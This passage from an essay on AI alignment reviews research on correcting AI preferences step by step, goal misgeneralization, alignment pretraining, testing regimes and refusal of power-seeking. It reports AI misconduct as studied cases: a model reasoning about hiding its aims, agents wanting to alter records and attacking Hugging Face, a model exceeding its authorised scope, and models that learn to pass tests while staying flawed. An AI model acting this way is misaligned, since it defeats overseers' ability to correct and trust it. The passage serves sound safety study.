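The overall risk therefore depends heavily on the number of steps at which a failure would be irrecoverable. Suppose the path to very powerful AI has twenty steps, each with a 10 per cent chance that a serious flaw gets past the tests. If every such flaw were fatal, the chance of getting through safely would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. If people could recover from a failure at any of the first seventeen steps, only the last three would count, and the chance would be $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent. Christiano expects the risk per step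 to fall as developers learn, while Yudkowsky expects it to rise steeply at the end, because the last steps bring options that no earlier system had.

He gives two further reasons for this in MIRI's list. First, developers can afford to let an agent fail a small task a million times, but not a huge engineering project, so its good behaviour must carry over from small tasks to the large one (item 11). Second, a system has to be fairly capable to deliberately fool its developers into thinking it is better than it is (item 13). If we know nothing else and guess that this problem is about the middle one to appear, then around half of the problems first arise in systems that can already hide them.

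The figure of one half is based on ignorance, much like the simple counting argument. In any case, some concealment has appeared early enough to study. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat reasoned about how to hide its aims, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to alter their records. Developers can now experiment on this problem while failures are survivable, but they have less reason to trust a good test result.

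Yudkowsky considers provoking later problems early, in the laboratory. According to item 13, developers would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise outside the laboratory. Doing this for only some of the problems would still help, but Yudkowsky expects any one that remains to be enough for disaster.

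### Searching for the situations that separate two goals

When developers know which feature might mislead an agent, they can vary it in training, as the CoinRun researchers did with the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which feature that is. In its main example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.

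Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns in maze $\theta$. The regret is how far this falls short of the best possible result in that maze:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, which picks the mix $\Lambda$ that gives the agent the most regret, and the agent tries to keep that worst case low:

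$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese, and the mouse keeps losing reward until it learns to go to the cheese.

An agent that plays perfectly in every maze has no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If minimizing worst-case regret gets the agent within $\varepsilon$ of that, its average regret is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of mazes from the same space, including the mix it meets after release. Ordinary training has no similar guarantee. If the cheese is away from the corner in only one training maze in a thousand and the reward is at most 1, training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average reward could produce a corner-seeking mouse, even if it would then fail in nearly every maze after release.

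Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three simple maze environments, varying the share of training mazes that separate the intended goal from the proxy. In two environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not always enough. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The regret-based methods usually worked with much smaller shares. The most advanced one made new mazes by editing existing ones and used the exact best score for each. It worked in all three environments at every share above zero tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

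That exact score came from an algorithm written for these mazes, and real developers would have to estimate it. A simple estimate is the best reward any attempt has earned in that maze so far. With this estimate, the maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the mazes that separated the goals, so the mouse rarely scored well there by luck. The estimate therefore stayed low and gave the adversary little evidence that the mouse was doing badly. The weaker methods also failed when the separating mazes were very rare, because their adversary could reuse only mazes it had already come across.

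The guarantee assumes that developers can train in the separating situations and that the reward there is correct. Developers can't safely meet either assumption with a real opportunity to escape human control, and the reward would be wrong for code with faults too subtle for any engineer to notice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the hopeful point that a more capable system should also be a better adversary. It could find or construct revealing situations that no human tester would think of, and many of these would be safe to train on.

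### Instilling values early

Developers can also try to influence which training-compatible preferences a model acquires by shaping what it learns before reward training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic articles and stories in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

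The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the added documents. On questions from a separate source, with no matching documents in training, the added documents lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate only from 45 to 31 per cent. The gain from the added documents lasted through later fine-tuning. When the prompt then asked for good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time and the model with the added documents 9 per cent.

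Surprisingly, a model given early training on documents about misbehaving AI behaved better after the same later training than one given ordinary text. Early text clearly affects later behavior, but developers can't yet assume that good examples will make a model better and bad ones will make it worse.

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did in its experiment with the same documents. The documents' effect faded in tests that resembled them less. In OpenAI's chat tests, a model trained on documents about good AI behaviour and one trained on documents about bad AI behaviour both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. This may be because both kinds of document make the idea of AI alignment more prominent for the model. If so, the documents did not work by teaching the model which choice to make.

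Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a specification, a written account of how a model should behave. Two models with identical later training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described. Developers would want this effect if the later training is compatible with several different preferences.

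In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such values hold. Their models acted as dispatchers choosing a crew for a trading ship. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the most profitable crew 92 per cent of the time.

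The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it had been trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about it. It could still state the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who tested it by asking about its values would have missed the change in its behaviour.

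The 2 per cent had such a large effect because the other examples did not favour either motive. This is encouraging for correction, since a few well-chosen examples can change a preference that a developer knows is wrong. But for the same reason, a few mistakes in a large dataset can undo a good preference.

To test how far the values spread, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final examples. The largest model followed those two rules 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 per cent if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the documents also stopped demonstrating the two rules and only described them. This matters because nobody can safely demonstrate every situation a powerful agent will face. In an experiment with a different model, reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents more than supervised examples did. Some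 models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers caution that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones.

A model can also hold a belief firmly without the belief having its intended effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on documents until it maintained, even in debate and under hostile prompts, that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. According to the paper's subtitle, this belief did not protect the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat. Putting a similar message in the training prompt did help, as it had for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

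### Training values during reinforcement learning

Later training may do less damage to good values if it also rewards them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI mixed a small amount of training that rewards good values into ordinary reinforcement learning. This training used realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model trained for the same amount without these conversations.

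A model trained on good behaviour only in conversations about health also became less deceptive and cheated less in other fields. This resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, and it is better evidence for lasting good behaviour than the experiments with documents alone.

The model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, and it followed helpful instructions about as well as the comparison model. When the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than another model's did. But that other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they need further work to separate that general effect from the effect of the model's specific training.

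The choice of values may affect how well they last. Liu and colleagues trained copies of a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted into the conversation a reply that went against those values. Copies were more likely to return to their trained values if the six produced similar patterns of activity inside the model. The correlation was 0.43, which suggests that developers could make a model somewhat more robust by choosing values that produce similar activity. The written descriptions of the values were little help in making that choice.

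### Automated correction of known failures

If correction has to keep pace with rapid progress, AI systems may have to do much of it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a test of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, all of which public tests already measure, such as deception, flattery and giving in to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, checked its scores and tried again. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

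The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, found effective fixes for all ten. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that they closed 85 per cent of what it calls the safety gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve the results.

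This is direct evidence that some corrections carry over to larger models, as the stepwise case requires. The main limit is that the agents improved scores on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure, which is reflected in the narrower title of one version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Also, a model 4.7 times larger might not have any options that the smaller one lacked.

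The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies two obstacles to going further. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and the AI systems doing the research may be scheming. The essay proposes starting with experimental work, where results are easier to check, and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest of the research. The ten fixes fit this plan well because a score on an unused test is easy to check.

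In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The tests had found a problem that training had not removed. OpenAI had good reason to test for this problem, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. By contrast, when it released the flattering GPT-4o in 2025, none of its release tests measured flattery. Both cases suggest that tests work well for failures that developers have already experienced. Shelving Astra kept a flawed model from the public, but it does not show that retraining can remove the flaw.

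### When testing selects for passing

Testing and retraining can also produce a model that merely passes. Suppose a flawed model fails a test, and each round of retraining has a 30 per cent chance of correcting its preference and a 10 per cent chance of only teaching it to pass. Otherwise it fails again and the developers repeat the process. The model will almost certainly pass in the end, and the chance that it is still flawed when it does is

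$$\frac{0.10}{0.30 + 0.10} = 25\%$$

More rounds of testing and retraining don't change this figure, but a second test that developers never train against could reduce it. If that test catches 80 per cent of the hidden flaws and every corrected model passes it, a model that passes both tests has about a 6 per cent chance of being flawed. But if developers retrain a model that fails the second test until it passes, that test is no longer an independent check.

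In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated this kind of selection over many generations. The models are collections of "beliefs" rather than neural networks. Each belief has a true value, which is how good its effects are, and a signal, which is how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with better test results leave more copies in the next generation, just as successful AI systems tend to supply the data and designs for later ones.

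If signals and true values follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25 per cent if the test is uninformative ($\rho = 0$) and about 10 per cent if it is quite good ($\rho = 0.8$). With an uninformative test, selection raised the average share to about 35 per cent, because beliefs that look good spread whether or not they do harm. In a harder version, a group of deceptive beliefs looked just as good on the test as the beneficial ones. Even when this group made up a tenth of the available beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 per cent.

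Eicher then tried several remedies. Tests that changed to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value when used alone. Making the tests steadily better at detecting true value reduced deception, but the models' test scores fell as well, which might make a company reluctant to do it. The best result came from combining changing tests, better detection and random variation between generations. Deceptive beliefs then fell by about 9 percentage points compared with the basic simulation and true value rose, while test scores stayed about the same. (The paper's conclusion describes the scores as improved, but its own statistics show no significant difference.)

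The simulation can't show how often any of this happens to real models, since its beliefs are independent and keep fixed values. Eicher also did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The result is still a useful warning about a fixed set of tests, and it supports improving the tests' accuracy and changing their content together. A real model that understands testing could be harder to catch than any belief in the simulation, because it could adapt to the new tests too.

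### How close does the match have to be?

Correcting an agent's preferences step by step is much easier if they only need to be roughly right. Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile is a reason to doubt that roughly right preferences are enough, but mainly for an agent that decides the whole future by its own preferences.

For the first powerful AI, though, he asks for much less. He writes on MIRI's site that he would accept a system that does one enormous task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He explicitly doesn't require perfect human values, and thinks that almost all the difficulty lies in getting any real chance of survivors. He still expects failure because, as he argues in items 6 and 7 of the list, the task must be powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and no weak and safe action would achieve this.

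Carlsmith also does without an exact match, and relies on the agent's refusal to do certain things. How reliable the refusal must be depends on how often it matters. Suppose an agent accepts a real chance to seize power with probability $\delta$ each time one arises, independently of the other times. The chance that it declines all $N$ of them is

$$(1-\delta)^N$$

If $\delta$ is one in 10,000, the probability that the agent refuses every chance is about 90 per cent for 1,000 chances but only about one in 22,000 for 100,000. Developers can therefore improve safety by giving the agent fewer such chances as well as by training it to refuse them. This calculation assumes that the agent's choices are independent, which may not hold across copies of one model. The copies share the same weights, so an argument that leads one to accept may lead the others to accept too.

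Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks people will need AI to do. Christiano expects that many closely supervised systems can advance science and defence gradually, which would let developers limit each system's opportunities to seize power and correct its preferences between steps. But if safety depends on one system doing something that nobody can supervise or repeat, that system's aversion to seizing power has to hold the first time it has a real chance.
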